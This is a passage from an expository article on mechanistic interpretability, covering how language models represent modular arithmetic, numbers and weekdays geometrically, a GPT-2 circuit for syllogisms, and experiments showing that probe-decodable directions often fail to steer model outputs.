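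The Clock and the Pizza would give the same plot of the embeddings but produce different outputs. With the Clock, the score of a candidate c depends only on a + b − c, while with the Pizza it also depends on how far apart a and b are. If a pure Pizza network's scores were proportional to the distance between the midpoint and the centre, terms that depend only on a + b − c would explain about 81% of the variance in its scores. Those terms explained 95% in the network of Nanda and colleagues, which suggests that it uses the Clock.

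Structure can also be present without being visible. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers arranged the numbers, rather than to a messier algorithm, as they had thought. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which a network can do by rotation if the numbers lie around a circle in the order of their exponents. Analysed in that order, the embeddings again have only a few frequencies.

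### Helices and weekdays in language models

Something like the Clock also occurs in models trained on general text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as generalised helices and add them with the Clock method. A helix combines a line, along which a number's vector moves as the number grows, with one or more circles that repeat, for example, every 10 or every 100. On a circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so to add 38 and 27, the model adds 288° for the 8 and 252° for the 7. The sum is 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. If the line only shows that the answer is between 62 and 68, this last digit identifies it as 65.

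The models could in principle add using the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that they use circles for accuracy, and their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J, a 2021 language model, would be considerably less accurate with only the line because its linear representation is noisy. Their work provides the closest known case of a general-purpose language model that has learned an arithmetic rule as a geometric operation, but it concerns addition and isn't direct evidence about derivatives or syllogisms.

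Language models can also represent weekdays as a circle. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on problems such as which day comes two days after Monday (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). PCA plots of the hidden states show the circle in many layers but not all, and much of the linear structure in the plots comes from the number of days being added. In Mistral, they found a plane that shows the circle clearly by using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into a few simpler parts. Intervening on this circle can systematically change the model's answers.

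That still doesn't show what the space between the days means. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the hidden state along it at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at each point on the curve affects a late layer. Hidden states from real text tend to lie where this sensitivity is low, and on the curve it was low only around the seven days. Vectors from tens of thousands of web text excerpts also clustered at the days, and the arcs between them were empty.

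The arc from Monday to Tuesday does not seem to represent the hours of Monday. In prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", the time of day shifted the vector along the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the hidden state along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train. Moving it the same distance along the part of the morning-to-evening difference that lies off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

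Seven separate states are enough to add whole days by rotation, so these findings are compatible with a weekday rule. But they also show how steering can make a structure look meaningful. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state along the same curve near the output, at layer 28, the predictions changed more smoothly, probably because a mixture of two late states produces a mixture of two predictions. A researcher who steered only there might conclude that the model represents a continuum of days. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

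### How GPT-2 completes a syllogism

The most detailed evidence of a mechanism for logic concerns the syllogism Barbara. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters as terms. They counted a prompt as solved if the model gave C a higher score than B.

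To find the parts involved, they corrupted the prompt by changing the second B to a new letter: "All A are B. All D are C." This breaks the chain, and B becomes the better continuation. They then copied the outputs of individual *attention heads*, the separate units within an attention layer, from the clean run into the corrupted one. The heads that restored C suggested the following mechanism:

1. Early heads favour B, because the words "A are" were followed by B in the first premise.
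2. Other heads detect at the second B that this letter has occurred before.
3. At the token C, a head in layer 11 reads this information and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the prediction changes from B to C.

Kim and colleagues tested this circuit with mean ablation. Removing its heads reduced performance step by step, and keeping only its heads restored the model's full performance. The results were the same when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All A are B" to "Each A is B". The mechanism is therefore independent of content as long as the terms are only symbols.

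Beliefs about the world interfere when the arguments use real words instead of letters. The circuit was still necessary for both true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). But keeping only the circuit restored performance only when the premises were true, so other heads must contribute when they are false. Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, such as "men", which should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". The difference between the two answers' scores fell by an average of 0.66 with words, compared with 0.00 with letters, although the drop with words varied widely between examples (standard deviation 1.27).

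Transfer to other syllogisms was partial. GPT-2 Medium completed four of 15 valid forms with at least 60% accuracy, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. These were Barbara and three forms that combine an "all" premise with a "some" premise. Accuracy was below 60% on every form with a negative premise, and it was 4% on one of these, Camestres. The model chooses between two terms, so guessing would give 50%, and at 4% it almost always preferred the wrong term.

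The mechanism looks similar in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, which had compatible patterns. Two small Qwen2.5 models instead suppressed the repeated term at the last token, and the smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern. A model with a compatible pattern can still get most answers wrong. Pythia-1B solved only 30% of the prompts with letters, compared with 100% for Llama-3.2-1B.

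The evidence that GPT-2 uses this mechanism is strong. It is less clear that the mechanism is the rule Barbara, because suppressing the repeated term and copying the remaining one gives the right answer without checking that the conclusion follows from the premises. The same procedure would presumably complete "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, although that argument is invalid. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results do not rule this out. They describe the circuit as a kind of error correction, unlike the way an expert would apply a rule of inference, and conclude that such mechanisms do not involve abstract logical primitives. A linear probe could identify Barbara syllogisms in this model without revealing how the model completes them.

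### Directions that can be read but not steered

In several recent experiments, a probe could easily decode a variable, but steering along the same direction had little effect. The largest, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), covers six sizes of Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At every size, a linear probe could predict the target from the hidden state with an AUROC of at least 0.99 by training step 1,000. The models' own answer scores took much longer to become informative. For the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

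Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other five effects had the wrong sign, all within the first 2,000 training steps. About two results would fall outside this range by chance, so the exceptions deserve little weight.

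The experiment shows that a direction can be good for reading a variable but useless for steering. It is weaker evidence that the models did not use the variable. At the standard strength, steering changed the answer score by at most 0.016, which shifts the odds between two answers by less than 2%, and random directions also had tiny effects. Xun reports that greater strengths made no difference in the null cases. But the experiment had no positive control, such as a patch of the whole hidden state, to show that an intervention at that layer and token could change the answer at all. The model may have read the variable at another layer or token, or from another copy, as in the two-coordinate example.

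Xun also argues that the models use the probe direction less and less, because the hidden state's component along it grew up to 57-fold while the steering effect divided by this component stayed below 0.11%. This ratio is misleading because, if a push of fixed size always has the same effect, a 57-fold increase in the component divides the ratio by 57 but multiplies the component's total influence on the answer by 57.

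In other experiments on Pythia, changing the hidden state along probe directions did affect the output. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". For a pair like "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", they took the hidden state for one sentence and replaced only its component along a chosen direction with the other sentence's. They measured how much this raised the odds of the verb that fits the other sentence. The table shows the logarithm of this increase for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over tasks and layers.

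| Direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds by about 31, so the probe found a direction that the model uses. The first principal component, which PCA finds without labels, multiplies them by about 6. Unlike Xun, Arora and colleagues used fully trained models, swapped natural values instead of adding a fixed vector, and took the token with the largest effect in each layer. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference in tasks.

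Swapping along the direction found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, had almost no effect. The classifier's weights are the difference between the class averages, rescaled to favour coordinates with little random variation. This rescaling is why the probe in the two-coordinate example ignores the coordinate that the model uses. With 400 training examples and thousands of coordinates, the classifier also had too little data to estimate that variation well. Swapping along other directions in the same hidden states had large effects, so the null result reflects the choice of direction.

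Distributed alignment search has the opposite weakness. It looks for the direction that changes the output most when swapped, so it can find an effect even when the model has no relevant structure. As a control task, Arora and colleagues also trained it to make the model switch between the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Subtracting the effect on this task removed most of the method's advantage, and it then scored below the linear probe. It even had an effect in a model with random weights. A method that searches for effects therefore needs a control task as much as a flexible probe does.

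Sometimes an intervention should have no effect, because the behaviour never depended on the variable. Walsh and Barkett (2026, *Representation Without Control*) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes paper gains and losses from realised ones, a distinction that affects the risks people take. A difference-of-means direction at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones. Steering along it did not change the median bet or the median risk rating at any strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the direction, which looks more like a general disturbance than control.

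But the language models tested did not reliably show the human pattern. When asked to tell the cases apart, Gemma classified 52% of the scenarios correctly, close to chance, and steering raised the share it called "realised" only from 14.0% to 19.8%. (Some prompts in this test contained the instructions twice by mistake.) The direction may just reflect wording that differs between the two kinds of prompt. For this task, the model apparently did not use what the probe found, at least at that layer and token.

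In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, then erased the direction that a probe uses to separate true from false statements. This flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole does affect behaviour, despite the paper's title. The difference between what the probe can decode and what affects the answers appears when one breaks the direction into parts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and removed 16 at a time.

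| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features aligned with the probe that also strongly affect the answer | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | less than 1% |

Similarity to the probe is thus a poor guide to which features drive the answer, although the most similar features still matter far more than random ones. Accounting for how active each feature is largely solves this problem. When the 16 features in the third row were removed, 86 of 90 flips in one test went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal mainly made "False" more likely, so the experiment does not show that the model lost its ability to tell true statements from false ones.

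### When one vector cannot test a rule

Most of these experiments add or remove the same vector for every input. That suits a label, but a rule may require a different change for each input. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B write out its reasoning on 25 tasks, then copied the resulting hidden states, one at a time, into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. For each question, they built a direction from the states that produced the correct answer and those that did not. Turning the hidden state towards this direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average.

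A researcher who had tried only the averaged direction would have concluded that nothing in these states helps the model answer. But the individual directions are not evidence of a general reasoning mechanism. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to choose the states, so a direction may partly encode the answer itself. Answers that differ between questions would then cancel in the average. Encoded answers can't fully explain the results, because on arithmetic problems the model wrote out short calculations before it answered. Still, accuracy did not improve when they trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone.

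In the toy code for calculus, a difference-of-means vector between functions and their derivatives cannot be used for steering, because it is zero over a balanced set of functions. Differentiation moves sin u, stored as (1, 0), by (−1, 1), and it moves −sin u, stored as (−1, 0), by (1, −1), so the two changes cancel when averaged.

Patching the rule's input is a better test. If a researcher replaces the pair for 8 sin u with (3, 4), which stands for 3 sin u + 4 cos u, a model that uses the code should answer 3 cos u − 4 sin u instead of 8 cos u. Repeating the patch with functions that were not in the training data would test both how the rule is organised and whether the model uses it.
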